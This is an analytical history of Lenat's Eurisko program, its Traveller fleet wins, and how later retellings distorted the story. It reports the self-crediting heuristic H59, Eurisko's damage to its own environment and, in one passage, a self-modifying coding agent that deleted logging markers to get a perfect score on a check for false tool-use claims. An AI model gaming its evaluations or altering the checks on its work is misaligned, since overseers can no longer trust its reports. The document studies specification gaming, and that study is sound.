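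Some evidence supported the idea. Lenat reports that when he first had heuristics modify other heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. H1 applied only when fewer than a fifth of an action's results were valuable, and the program's standard message in such cases was "over four-fifths are trash". Since every unit recorded its creator, Eurisko could easily have detected that machine-made heuristics were worse on average. The mistake was to treat all of them as bad when only most were, because the purpose of producing so many poor heuristics was to find the few good ones.

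Eurisko also needed a way to remove heuristics. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat calls the creation and modification of heuristics "potentially explosive", which is why he thought it should happen only rarely. H2 already deleted failures, but it evaluated each heuristic by its own record and deleted it only when its Worth was very low. The new rule removed heuristics without using their individual records.

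How lucky the escape was depends on the order in which Eurisko deleted heuristics. If the order was random, and all of the 300 or so machine-made heuristics that Lenat had counted by April 1981 were still there, the program would on average have removed about 150 before reaching the rule responsible. But it may have started with the newest. In the log of 20 March, it examined five new variants of H1 in order from the newest, H1-5, to the oldest, H1-1. If it chose heuristics for deletion in the same way, a newly made rule would have been near the front. Either way, "one of the first" implies that Eurisko may have deleted a few others before that rule. Lenat does not say how many, or whether he restored them.

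H59 made the scores misleading but deleted no heuristics, and Lenat could have corrected the scores by removing its name from the lists. The second rule put the heuristics themselves at risk, because its deletions would have been permanent without a backup copy. H59 also grew stronger the longer it ran, while the second rule was bound to delete itself eventually if the program applied it consistently.

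The protected meta-level would not necessarily have prevented the second fault. Deleting heuristics was a normal operation, and the rule could do it without altering any protected code or falsifying any record. Stopping it would have required a separate restriction, such as a limit on how many heuristics the program could delete at once, and Lenat does not mention one.

### Whether H59 cheated

Johnson writes that H59 "in effect, had learned how to cheat", while Lenat uses a milder word, "finessing". Johnson's "in effect" matters because a person who cheats normally knows the rules and breaks them for some advantage. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 represented its own Worth as a goal or predicted that signing conjectures would raise it.

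He does not explain how H59 arose, but the logs suggest how it could have happened by accident. They show that when the program specialised a heuristic, it often chose the part to change at random. One such change replaced H1's name with that of a variant, H1-2, in the code that calculated the Worth of new conjectures. Heuristics like H1 already contained instructions for crediting themselves. To behave like H59, a heuristic needed only to run such an instruction whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, regardless of its source. Most random changes were useless, but one that produced this behaviour would have raised the heuristic's own score, so the program would have kept the heuristic and preferred it to others.

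The variation was not completely blind, since heuristics decided which units to change, and Lenat removed or rewarded some of the results. But there is no sign that either the program or Lenat was looking for a way to gain credit without work, so "cheating" is misleading as an explanation of how H59 came about. It is a fair description of the result, because H59 received a reward meant for contributors without contributing. Biologists use the word in the same way for microbes that benefit from a shared resource without helping to produce it.

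The word fits a recent case somewhat better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent, built on a language model, that tries to improve itself by rewriting its own code. Some versions falsely claimed to have used tools such as software tests. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims and scored it with a check that relied on special markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, so the check no longer detected anything. Like H59, it changed the records that the evaluation depended on. But the agent broke an explicit instruction not to change the markers, while Lenat mentions no instruction that H59 violated. This does not establish that the agent intended to deceive anyone.

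## What Lenat concluded, 1982 to 1991

In his 1983 article on Eurisko, Lenat wrote that the program had found lucky interactions among rules and "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen. Most of them concerned fine details of the Traveller rules, so he expected few to apply to real ships. He did not think Eurisko had discovered anything important about naval warfare, but this did not bother him because his aim had been to win the tournament.

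### Loopholes and common sense

Lenat thought that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to have gaps, and he had counted on them to help him. The 1981 fleet relied on several. For example, the rules set no limit on missiles or on repairs during a battle, though a real navy has limits on both.

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) reports that the organisers' rule changes for 1982 introduced "more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". His example is a damaged ship that fired on itself and sank so as not to reduce the whole fleet's agility. The story that Traveller players tell about the 1982 fleet therefore goes back to Lenat, 26 years before Gladwell's article. But Lenat describes this only as a loophole in the new rules, and does not say that any ship did it in a tournament battle.

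In the same passage, Lenat explains one of the changes. AM had a heuristic of giving a function the same input twice. In the fleet game, this suggested using the same ships both as warships and as the fuel tenders that had to stay in reserve. Fresh ships could then replace damaged ones in the line. Lenat says the organisers found this too powerful and made the exchange slower from 1982.

Lenat also thought that human players had missed so much because they relied on rules from real life. Eurisko had no common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Lenat suggests that Eurisko's first defeat in the tournament may be the sign that it has "arrived". The joke is that a program with common sense would share the human players' preconceptions, enter a conventional fleet and lose to a less conventional one.

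This explanation fits the fact that nearly all the 1981 entrants brought similar fleets. But a lack of common sense was probably not essential, because the runner-up had a fleet much like Lenat's and apparently no discovery program. Eurisko also started with some preconceptions, since Lenat gave it a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Its advantage may have been that it tested designs in simulated battles and followed even odd results, which a patient person with the same simulator could also have done.

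### Where automated discovery should work

Lenat used the fleet game and Eurisko's other subjects to work out when a discovery program is likely to succeed. His 1983 article gives seven conditions:

| Condition | How the fleet game compares |
|---|---|
| People have explored the subject as little as possible | The revised High Guard was about a year old, and most players had settled on one type of fleet |
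| The program can carry out experiments or simulate them | Eurisko could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes |
| The search space is too large to search exhaustively, but good results are not too rare | There were roughly 10^50 designs for a single ship; Lenat does not estimate how many were good |
| There are many kinds of objects and operators, related in many ways | Lenat entered 146 units for weapons, defences, types of damage and so on |
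| Many heuristics apply, and there is no good algorithm | The publisher's linear programming model had favoured the wrong fleet |
| There are ways to generate, prune and evaluate ideas, but not algorithms for all three | Eurisko mutated fleets, discarded illegal ones and simulated battles |
| The representation suits the subject, so that small changes usually make sense | Lenat thought his choice of slots explained why Eurisko was good at finding design rules |

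Lenat adds that the same conditions, taken to extremes, also favour the discovery of new heuristics. If a field is so new that it has no experts, any useful heuristic the program finds will be welcome.

Lenat puts the fleet game in this category and says it had no human experts yet. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's account of "experienced" players jeering at his fleets. These players had plenty of practice, but they had agreed on the twenty-ship fleet early and left most of the alternatives untried, so the game was still largely unexplored.

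The game's greatest advantage was in simulation. Lenat warns that a discovery program cannot go beyond the knowledge in its simulator. Given a simulation of Newtonian mechanics, it might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's. This limit did not matter in the fleet game, because the tournament used the same rules Lenat entered. If his units were accurate, any loophole that worked in the simulation would also work in San Mateo.

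Eurisko also worked on chip design. Johnson reports that it invented a memory cell that, in Lenat's words, "can be realized most efficiently on the surface of a Mobius strip". The program worked with simplified conduction paths, and Lenat relied on James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, to find ways of making its designs in hardware, whereas the fleets needed no such expert.

The existence of 10^50 possible fleet designs is limited evidence that good ones were hard to find. Lenat says that about one in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting. He thought the task would have been hopeless in the 1980s if the figure had been one in a billion, and that nobody would have needed an AI program if it had been one in five. He gives no such figure for fleets. If adding armour or ships usually improved a fleet on its own, a simple program that kept each improvement could have made much progress.

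The fleet game also barely meets the sixth condition. Eurisko could use arithmetic to check whether a fleet was legal, and it could fight a battle by following the rulebook, except for deciding when to stop. It needed heuristics mainly to generate new designs.

Lenat admits that his reasoning is circular. He says the fleet game and three-dimensional chip design met the conditions best, and these were the two subjects in which Eurisko found valuable concepts and heuristics. But he had derived the conditions from those same experiences. He leaves the test to future work, in which a researcher could rate a new subject against the conditions before running the program.

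Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had left little for it to find, or that he had organised its mathematical knowledge too rigidly, but one failed attempt was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

### Why AM and Eurisko appeared to work

Lenat came to regard the representation as one of the most important conditions. He developed this idea with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), they ask why AM had succeeded in mathematics when the same approach was so hard to apply to heuristics.

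Much of the answer, which Lenat also gives in his 1983 article, lies in Lisp, the programming language he used for both programs. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, also a meaningful concept. AM was in effect exploring small Lisp programs. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so a small change to a program that defined one mathematical concept often produced a program that defined another.

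Short definitions mattered because AM changed their code without regard to its meaning. In a language with 20 symbols, for example, a blind search for a useful concept that takes three symbols to write has to consider 8,000 possible expressions, and a search for one that takes ten has to consider about 10 trillion. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes produced useful concepts less and less often.

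In early versions of Eurisko, each heuristic had two main slots, If and Then, and many of these slots held more than a page of code. Random changes to code of that length nearly always ruined it. Over about six years, Lenat and his colleagues divided the code among many specialised slots. For example, they noticed that many heuristics ended by printing a message, so they moved those instructions into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes to heuristics produced useful results much more often.

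Fleets suited Eurisko partly because players already described a ship by about 50 separate choices, such as its armour and agility. If the program changed a ship's agility from 3 to 2, the result was still a ship, and a simple check showed whether it broke a rule. Lenat had to work for years to find a good representation for heuristics, but Traveller's designers had already supplied much of one for ships.

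A good representation can also contain part of the answer. In chip design, Eurisko quickly reinvented the silicon diode and a common type of transistor. Lenat explains that both were "short sentences in the language we had defined", with verbs for placing materials next to each other and applying electric fields. People who knew how transistors worked had chosen that language. This objection is weaker for the fleets, because Lenat had never played Traveller and he started the program with a conventional fleet.

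### The person reading the output

Lenat and Brown also ask "where the meaning really resides" in AM's concepts. Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT who rebuilt parts of Lenat's programs, gives a clear example. After AM had loosened its equality test to check only size, it searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that both (A B C) and (X Y Z) became (T T T).

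Haase points out in *Discovery Systems* (1986) that AM rated this class of lists interesting because of how it had arisen, and that Lenat renamed it "Numbers". The name makes readers think of counting and arithmetic, though AM had only lists of Ts and operations on them. Those operations did behave like arithmetic, so the discovery was real, but Lenat, not AM, recognised what the lists represented.

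The fleets' success depended less on this kind of interpretation. Dice and damage tables decided the battles regardless of what anyone called the ships, and the opponents who surrendered had no reason to flatter the program. In this respect the tournament wins are better evidence than AM's mathematics. Lenat still interpreted results during the search, recognising the value of some ideas when Eurisko did not, and he claimed 60 percent of the credit.

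### What the critics found

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed Lenat and Brown's paper in August 1984, directly after a criticism of AM by Ritchie and Hanna (1984). They complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, so other researchers could not build on the work. AM was their main example because its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance.

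Their complaint was about AM, but it applies to Eurisko at least as well. Lenat's articles leave out the formula for Worth, the contents of the protected meta-level and most of the 1982 fleet, so a reader could understand the general method but not rebuild the program that won. These omissions make it difficult to say which parts of Eurisko were responsible for the wins, though they don't cast doubt on the wins themselves, which other people witnessed.

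Researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his own results. In a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. By contrast, Haase (1987), in a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, thought Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were unusual in a field where researchers tended to drop a project after a few examples.

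Lenat spent years on the question and changed his mind in public, but his explanations came after the results and he did few experiments to test them. For example, he could have run AM with its concepts written in a less suitable language. If AM had then failed, that would have strongly supported the explanation based on Lisp.

Haase accepted that explanation but thought it incomplete. By his count, multiplication was one small change away from the concepts AM started with, and finding a number's divisors was five changes away. Even an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. The harder step was to form new concepts along the way, such as numbers and primes, that guided the program's search.

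For this to continue, a program must be able to use its new concepts as it uses its old ones. Haase found that AM sometimes failed to do so. CANONIZE, the heuristic that had produced the lists of Ts, recognised only a few ways of altering lists, such as reordering their elements or deleting some. A list of identical Ts has too little structure for CANONIZE to work on. AM used the heuristic only once, to get from lists to numbers. A more general version might have gone on to group numbers by their remainders after division, the kind of step Haase hoped his own program, Cyrano, would take.

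Haase saw Eurisko's heuristics about heuristics as Lenat's attempt to solve this problem. He thought they failed to keep new concepts usable, because the only measure of a good representation was how well the heuristics that used it performed. H59 shows that this measure could also be false. But he thought it unfair to dismiss the idea altogether. A program still needs some way to change its methods as its subject changes, and heuristics about heuristics can help it choose which directions to pursue.

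Haase's analysis also shows that the fleet game was a limited test. He distinguishes programs that search within a fixed set of terms from programs that add new terms, and he considers the second kind much more powerful. The Traveller rules fixed what a ship could be. Eurisko found new designs and rules for choosing among them, but Lenat reports few new concepts. Over a hundred of the units Eurisko created for the game were routine records of tasks, one for each concept Lenat had entered.

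When Eurisko's chip designs began to have dozens or even hundreds of parts, the program replaced its overloaded Parts slot with separate slots for gates, wires and several kinds of region. This is better evidence than the fleets' tournament wins that Eurisko could develop new ways of describing a subject. Haase continued this line of research in a doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery* (Haase, 1990), which Marvin Minsky supervised.

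### From Eurisko to Cyc

In 1983 Lenat still expected to make progress by improving Eurisko's representation. The first version of his paper with Brown, quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), describes the difficulty of getting knowledge into programs as the main obstacle to building large AI systems. Most researchers were working on better tools for people to enter knowledge. Lenat and Brown thought it was just as important to find suitable ways of representing that knowledge, and they were trying to make Eurisko extend its own slots automatically.

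Within two years Lenat was working on a different solution. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue that machine learning and automatic programming had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. Cyc was a project to write that knowledge down, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. Lenat began it with Mary Shepherd in 1984, and moved to MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat (1995) recalls that they knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

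His 1983 article on Eurisko already contains hints of this change. He blames the program's failure to improve its control code partly on its poor grasp of programming. Eurisko also learned only simple models of its users, which did not surprise Lenat because it had no deep knowledge of how people behave with computers. He advises researchers to choose new fields until machines can match people's breadth of insight and range of analogies. Cyc was an attempt to supply that breadth.

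In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum generalized the argument. Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had helped develop expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge. They presented three main findings of AI research. According to the Knowledge Principle, a program needs to know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. Under the Breadth Hypothesis, it also has to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects in unexpected situations. The third is that researchers have to test their ideas by experiment on large problems. A longer journal version appeared in 1991.

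The fleet game fits the Knowledge Principle, since Eurisko's world was the rulebook, which Lenat had entered in detail. It is harder to reconcile with the Breadth Hypothesis. Human players were misled by an analogy between Traveller and real navies, which they relied on without much testing. Yet Eurisko also borrowed from a distant subject when it applied heuristics from mathematics to ships, and these helped. General knowledge was useful when the program could test its suggestions in simulated battles.

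Lenat later used the fleet game to explain why programs need common sense. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile, describes Eurisko's nightly suggestions as a mix of interesting, impractical and ridiculous. Lenat recalled that Eurisko once suggested winning by changing the rules. The profile says his morning corrections gave the program "a little common sense".

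In 1983 Lenat had called the absence of common sense an advantage. The two accounts are compatible if it helped in some parts of the work and hindered in others. Eurisko was free to propose fleets that an experienced player would have rejected at once, but it also wasted time on ideas that a person could immediately recognise as bad, many of which Lenat removed himself. Still, the emphasis had shifted from how the lack of common sense helped the program win, in the article on Eurisko, to how it made Lenat's help necessary, in the profile.

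### A strength and a bug

Lenat treated the fleets as a success and H59 as a bug. He did not present either as a warning about badly specified goals in his articles on Eurisko or in what he told Johnson.

From Lenat's point of view, Eurisko had the right goal in the fleet game. He wanted to win, and the program helped him do so. The organisers had expected something closer to a naval battle, but their rules failed to express what they wanted. Lenat calls them "chagrined", but he does not suggest that designers of other systems should learn from their experience. He was more interested in what the wins showed about heuristics. Lenat (1982) proposes a science of heuristics, which he calls heuretics, and offers AM and Eurisko as early experiments on where heuristics come from and what makes them powerful.

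H59 was different because it exploited Lenat's own measure. Worth was supposed to identify useful heuristics, but it gave a useless one almost the highest possible score. Lenat recognised that this type of fault was general and hard to prevent, but he treated it as a practical problem and moved on after describing the protected meta-level. His conclusions about automated discovery do not return to it. They require a program to have ways of evaluating its ideas, without requiring that those evaluations be protected from the program.

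In the same article, he treats another accident even more lightly. While comparing two of Lisp's tests for equality, Eurisko arrived at the concept of an atom, Lisp's name for an indivisible object. It then began overwriting part of the data attached to atoms, which could wreck the system it was running on. Lenat jokes that Eurisko, like humankind, "was able to destroy its environment" once it had discovered atoms. He adds that this was hard to prevent once the program could do it, but he does not connect the problem with H59.

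## How retellings changed the story, 1984 to 2026

Lenat drew few morals from the fleets or from H59, but since 1984 other writers have used the story to illustrate machine creativity, the advantages of being an underdog, self-improving software and badly specified goals. Details changed in the retellings, and several of the changes made the story fit its new moral better.

### A computer with a mind of its own

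Johnson's August 1984 article is one of the earliest popular accounts and still one of the most accurate. It gives the right number of ships, describes most of them as slow and heavily armoured, and explains the lifeboat and the ship that hunted lifeboats. It also quotes Lenat's 60/40 division of the credit.

Johnson was most interested in the program's originality. His title credits Eurisko with a mind of its own, and he writes that it designed the fleet according to "principles it discovered itself". Elsewhere he says only that Eurisko "arguably" shows the beginnings of an ability to learn from experience.

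Johnson does not describe the 1982 fleet in his article, and says only that Eurisko's heuristics were general enough to work under new rules. This made later mistakes easier to make, because readers who knew the story only from his article could not tell that the second fleet was nearly the opposite of the first.

Johnson also uses the game to explain how Eurisko rated concepts and recorded what had created them. He introduces Worth with the example of the energy gun, and writes that heuristics' names filled more and more of the My Creator slots as Eurisko played. Near the end of the article, he describes a heuristic that wrote its own name in the My Creator slots of the most valuable concepts. He presents this as a bug and does not connect it with the tournament. But because he had explained these slots through Traveller, a reader could easily assume that the heuristic arose while Eurisko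 was playing the game.

The same year, Richard Forsyth told another of Lenat's anecdotes in a book on expert systems, in a passage that Kenyon quotes on a web page. Forsyth writes that Eurisko noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, so it made a rule to delete any that a machine had made. "Luckily", he adds, the first machine-made rule it erased was that one.

Lenat wrote that the rule was "one of the first" to be removed. He also called the episode part of an ill-advised experiment, which Forsyth leaves out. Lenat did not say what led Eurisko to the rule. Forsyth's explanation is plausible, since most machine-made heuristics were poor, but it may be his own guess. These changes turn a failed experiment into a neat joke in which the program reaches a conclusion about itself and immediately acts on it.

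The joke supports Forsyth's larger claim that Eurisko's "meta-rules" gave it "a rudimentary self-consciousness". Lenat describes these rules more modestly. Eurisko had put its heuristics about heuristics in a separate category, mainly for what he calls aesthetic reasons. It kept the category after detecting that these rules took much longer to run on heuristics than on other concepts. That is useful bookkeeping, but it does not amount to self-consciousness. Forsyth is right, though, that the program spent much of its time on itself. In mathematics, it spent about a quarter of its running time trying to make new heuristics and new kinds of slots.

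### Drexler's human and AI team

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler uses the tournament result to illustrate "the power of a human/AI team", in a passage that a player quotes in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*. Drexler names Lenat and Eurisko together as the entrants, repeats the 60/40 split and correctly calls the 1982 fleet "very different". He makes one small error, writing that Lenat culled the designs each morning, when Lenat had said that he removed heuristics. The error is harmless because in both versions a person was selecting from the program's output.

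More importantly, Drexler does not mention loopholes. Finding gaps in a rulebook does not show that a program can design things that work in the physical world, and Lenat expected few of Eurisko's discoveries to apply to real ships. Omitting the loopholes makes the wins look like stronger evidence of general engineering ability than they are.

The book also brought the story back to Traveller players. Two players in the 1995 discussion among Munn and colleagues had come across it there. A third, Aaron DaMommio, remembered a magazine article from many years earlier that said all the ships in the fleet were identical, so losing one only reduced the fleet's firepower. This was nearly right, since 78 percent of the ships were identical, but it left out the lifeboat that decided the final. Clark used the printed list to correct DaMommio.

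Another version reversed the fleet's main characteristic by describing its slow ships as agile. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a player quotes a *Technology Review* article in which Eurisko outmanoeuvres lumbering battleships with "agile little spacecraft no one else had envisioned". The runner-up had in fact brought a similar fleet. One player corrected the claim about originality but still wrote that the runner-up's ships were agile too. Another player later described both of Lenat's fleets correctly.

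### Gladwell's underdog

*How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), a *New Yorker* article, uses Eurisko as an example of how underdogs win by ignoring convention. Its other examples include a girls' basketball team that defended the whole length of the court and T. E. Lawrence's attack on Aqaba from the desert.

Gladwell quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko bought an astronomical number of small ships with powerful weapons but "absolutely no defense and no mobility". They "just sat there", and one hit was enough to sink any of them. This fits neither fleet, but it resembles a combination of the two:

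| Description | Armour | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 fleet | Heavy | Slow |
| 1982 fleet | None on most ships | Very fast |
| Lenat's recollection in 2009 | None | None |

The mistake was probably Lenat's, since it appears in several sentences quoted directly from him 28 years after the first tournament. Part of his recollection is accurate. In the typical battle he described in 1983, most of the enemy ships each destroyed one of his in the first exchange, and he had enough ships to withstand the losses.

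In about 2010, jonoff, a user of the technology forum Hacker News, noticed that Gladwell's description conflicted with Johnson's and concluded that either Lenat had forgotten the winning strategy or Johnson's older article was wrong. The published ship list shows that Johnson's description is correct.

Gladwell also writes that the program ran for about a month, ten hours a night, on a hundred computers at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. That would be about 30,000 machine-hours, 60 times the 500 that Lenat reported for the first tournament. The month and the ten hours are believable, since two machines on that schedule would have run for a total of about 600 hours. But the hundred computers are hard to reconcile with Lenat's 1983 article, which mentions "one or more".

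In Gladwell's account of 1982, fleets could no longer sit still because the new rules rewarded agility, so Eurisko had its damaged ships sink themselves. He does not mention that most of Eurisko's ships were now fast. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* had described the sinking trick only as a loophole in the new rules, without saying that Lenat's fleet had used it. In 2009 Lenat was quoted as saying that Eurisko did use it.

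These changes affect his argument that insurgents succeed partly because they are willing to do what others find "socially horrifying". His two examples from Eurisko are sending "a thousand" defenceless, motionless ships into battle and sinking its own ships. The ship list contradicts the first, and there is no evidence from the time that the second happened in the tournament. Heavy armour is also a fairly conventional way to protect a warship. A better example would have been the threat that won Lenat a final, which was to repair his fleet forever behind a lifeboat that nobody could hit.

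Eurisko was also an odd underdog, because every player in the tournament had the same trillion credits. Lenat lacked experience of the game, but he had hundreds of hours of computing time. Gladwell's statistics, by contrast, come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who studied wars in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them overall, but 63.6 percent when it chose an unconventional strategy.

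The idea that an outsider could benefit from fewer preconceptions has better support. Lenat gave this explanation in 1983 and much the same one to Gladwell, though the runner-up's similar fleet suggests it was not the whole explanation.

### What Wikipedia combined

Wikipedia's article on Eurisko describes the 1981 fleet as "a large number of stationary, lightly armored ships with many small weapons". It cites Gladwell for this, but "lightly armored" is milder than his claim that the ships had no defence. "Many small weapons" is correct. The next sentences give the right number of ships and cite the issue of the publisher's magazine that printed the list.

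The article therefore cites evidence that disproves its own description. The mistake may have survived partly because the list is hard to read. The main ship's armour is the letter J in the middle of the code K952563-J41100-34003-0, which means nothing to readers who don't know Traveller's notation. The agility of 2 is easier to find, but they would still have to know that even this low rating means the ship can move.

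Wikipedia also says that in 1982 Eurisko could "continue to use much the same strategy" because it had discovered that it could destroy its own ships. Gladwell does not quite say this, but readers could naturally conclude it from his article, which mentions no other change to the fleet. Wikipedia's article on the TCS book repeats both descriptions.

Players have also confused the 1981 and 1982 fleets. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one player asked to see the "buffered planetoid fleet" of 1982, but Lenat had used asteroids only in 1981. *Note to Self* correctly calls the second fleet "almost the polar opposite" of the first, and its writer complains in a comment that people often fail to distinguish the two.

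According to Wikipedia, the wins also brought Lenat to the attention of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which then funded much of his later work. Wikipedia cites a 1986 Time-Life book, so the claim dates from a few years after the tournaments. But Lenat already thanks the agency, under its older name ARPA, for financial support in his 1983 article. He also thanks the US Navy's research office, and the contract number suggests that the Navy contract dates from 1980, before either win.

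This weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Lenat submitted the article in August 1982, after both tournaments, and does not say when ARPA's support began. The agency could have noticed him after the first win, or become more interested in a researcher it was already funding. *Note to Self* speculates that the game may instead have harmed Lenat's academic career, because universities did not take games seriously, but offers no evidence.

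### LessWrong and self-improvement

Gladwell's article also reached LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where a post called *How David Beats Goliath* quoted passages from it. The forum's wiki describes Eurisko differently, as "one of the first recursively self-improving systems". Recursive self-improvement usually means that each round of changes a system makes to itself makes the next round easier or more effective.

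Eurisko did use heuristics to produce other heuristics, and some of the new ones prevented it from repeating mistakes. It also changed some of its own Lisp code. Lisp has a fast equality test called EQ, which checks whether two things are the same object, and a slower one called EQUAL, which compares their contents. After conjecturing that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, Eurisko replaced one with the other in various places. Lenat reports that most of these changes were useless or caused bugs, but that a few were improvements.

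The description is therefore fair if it means only that Eurisko could improve some of its own parts. There is little evidence for the stronger meaning. Lenat does not report that discoveries came faster as the program accumulated heuristics, and Eurisko's attempts to improve its control code always failed. One of the largest improvements, splitting heuristics into small slots, came mainly from Lenat and his colleagues.

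According to the wiki, the organisers changed the rules one week before the second tournament. Lenat had told Johnson that they announced the *final* rules "a week or so" before it. Dropping "final" leaves out the months in which Lenat could have prepared using the February draft. This makes Eurisko look like a faster learner, which is the ability the wiki emphasises.

The wiki's account of H59 is better. It correctly explains that false credit mattered because it led Eurisko to run the heuristic more often. But it says the heuristic inserted its name as the creator of other useful heuristics, while Lenat had written that H59 claimed credit for conjectures. The wiki also compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses, though H59 spread its name rather than copies of itself.

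### Krakovna's list of misspecified goals

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains a list of examples of specification gaming. Eurisko's two entries are among the oldest. In DeepMind (2020), she and her colleagues compare the problem to the myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. They had collected about 60 examples by then.

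Krakovna's list grew from many people's contributions. A LessWrong post, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, had already collected cases such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for approaching a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. A later post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, refers readers to Krakovna's list as the central one and stresses that the examples are real behaviour, not theories about a future superintelligence. A commenter on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an Alignment Forum post about the list, reports that recent attention had brought in several new cases.

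This way of collecting examples helps explain the mistakes in the two Eurisko entries. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes H59 as a "game-playing agent" that "accrues points" by naming itself as the author of valuable items. It cites Johnson's article and credits Catherine Olsson and Stuart Armstrong for the example. But H59 was not playing a game, and the "points" were the Worth that Eurisko assigned to its heuristics. Johnson's use of Traveller to explain the slots may have caused the confusion.

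The entry for the fleets says that Eurisko exploited loopholes, such as by buying a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". It names Lenat's 1983 article as the source but gives the title and web address of Johnson's article. Both articles describe the ships as heavily armoured. The entry also describes "spending the trillion credits" on a huge number of ships, wording much closer to Gladwell's quotation of Lenat. The description probably came from there, directly or through someone's memory, with the older citations added later.

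Another version of the list corrects the entry for H59. It gives the intended goal as discovering valuable heuristics and the misspecified one as maximising the Worth of the heuristics credited with discoveries. For the fleets, it gives the intended goal as winning "within the 'spirit of the game'". That was the organisers' goal, not Lenat's, so the fleets count as specification gaming only from the organisers' point of view. H59 is a clearer case because its high score was useless to everyone.

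The list's moral is close to Lenat's own comment in 1983 that any hundred-page model of the world has gaps. Lenat had expected the gaps to help him win, whereas people who use the list expect them to cause trouble for designers. Olsson, then a researcher at Google, told Simonite (2018) that algorithms "do what you say, not what you meant".

Some Traveller players reached the same conclusion on their own. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one player accused Lenat of looking for loopholes like a lawyer. Another replied that the program had found them, and that a program has no information about the spirit of the rules beyond what the rules state.

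### Which changes matter

The table compares the main altered claims with the earliest evidence:

| Retold claim | Where it appears | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 1981 ships were "stationary" and "lightly armored" | Wikipedia | They were slow and heavily armoured |
| The 1982 fleet used "much the same strategy" | Wikipedia | Most ships were very fast and had no armour |
| The 1982 fleet sank its own damaged ships | Gladwell | In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat described this only as a loophole in the rules |
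| The organisers changed the rules a week before the event | LessWrong | They announced the final version about a week before |
| H59 was a game-playing agent that scored points | *Specification Gaming Examples* | It was a heuristic that raised its own Worth, and Lenat describes it under work on heuristics |
| The rule against machine-made rules was the first to go | Forsyth | It was "one of the first" |
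| The wins brought Lenat to DARPA's attention | Wikipedia | Lenat's 1983 article already thanks ARPA for funding |

Whether a change to the story matters depends on what the story is used to show. The order of deletion doesn't affect Forsyth's claim that Eurisko could make rules about its own rules, but it matters to anyone who uses the story to think about safety. If the rule deleted itself first, the program lost no other heuristics, whereas "one of the first" implies that it may have lost some before the problem ended. The DARPA claim affects Lenat's biography more than any conclusion about AI.

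Retellings that wrongly describe the 1981 fleet as stationary and defenceless are still right that Eurisko exploited the rules, but they obscure how it did so. Neither trait is a loophole, so readers can't see why such ships would win. The correct description includes the real loopholes, such as the asteroid hulls and the drop tanks.

The mistake about the second fleet makes Eurisko's achievement look smaller. That fleet was so different from the first that Lenat and the program must have reconsidered most of their earlier choices. Winning again with the same ships and one new trick would have left the program little to learn. The true story is therefore better evidence of adaptability than the altered one, although it is uncertain when the work started, which still limits what the story can prove.

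Describing H59 as an agent that scored points in a game by a trick suggests a fault in the scoring, which a designer might fix by changing the rules for points. H59 instead changed the record of which heuristic had made a discovery, so a better formula for Worth would not have stopped it. The word "agent" also suggests that the whole program benefited, when only one heuristic gained and the program's own measure of success became less reliable.

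### Lenat's disappearing 60 percent

The most important change concerns Lenat's part in the work. He had claimed 60 percent of the credit because he regularly reviewed the program's results. Johnson repeats the percentage but writes that Lenat helped only "occasionally" after reading the night's results. Drexler's main point is the partnership between Lenat and Eurisko. In Gladwell's version, Lenat gave no advice, did not steer the program strategically and "simply let Eurisko figure things out for itself". Wikipedia mentions that Lenat submitted the winning fleet but not that he helped design it. In Krakovna's list, Eurisko wins the competition by itself.

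Lenat's role shrank unevenly across the retellings. LessWrong's wiki still mentions that he checked the program in the mornings, removed errors and unpromising heuristics, and sometimes added new ones. A 2016 magazine profile also describes his morning corrections. The versions that leave out his role are mainly those whose moral works best if the program acted independently, such as Gladwell's story of an outsider who knew only the rulebook.

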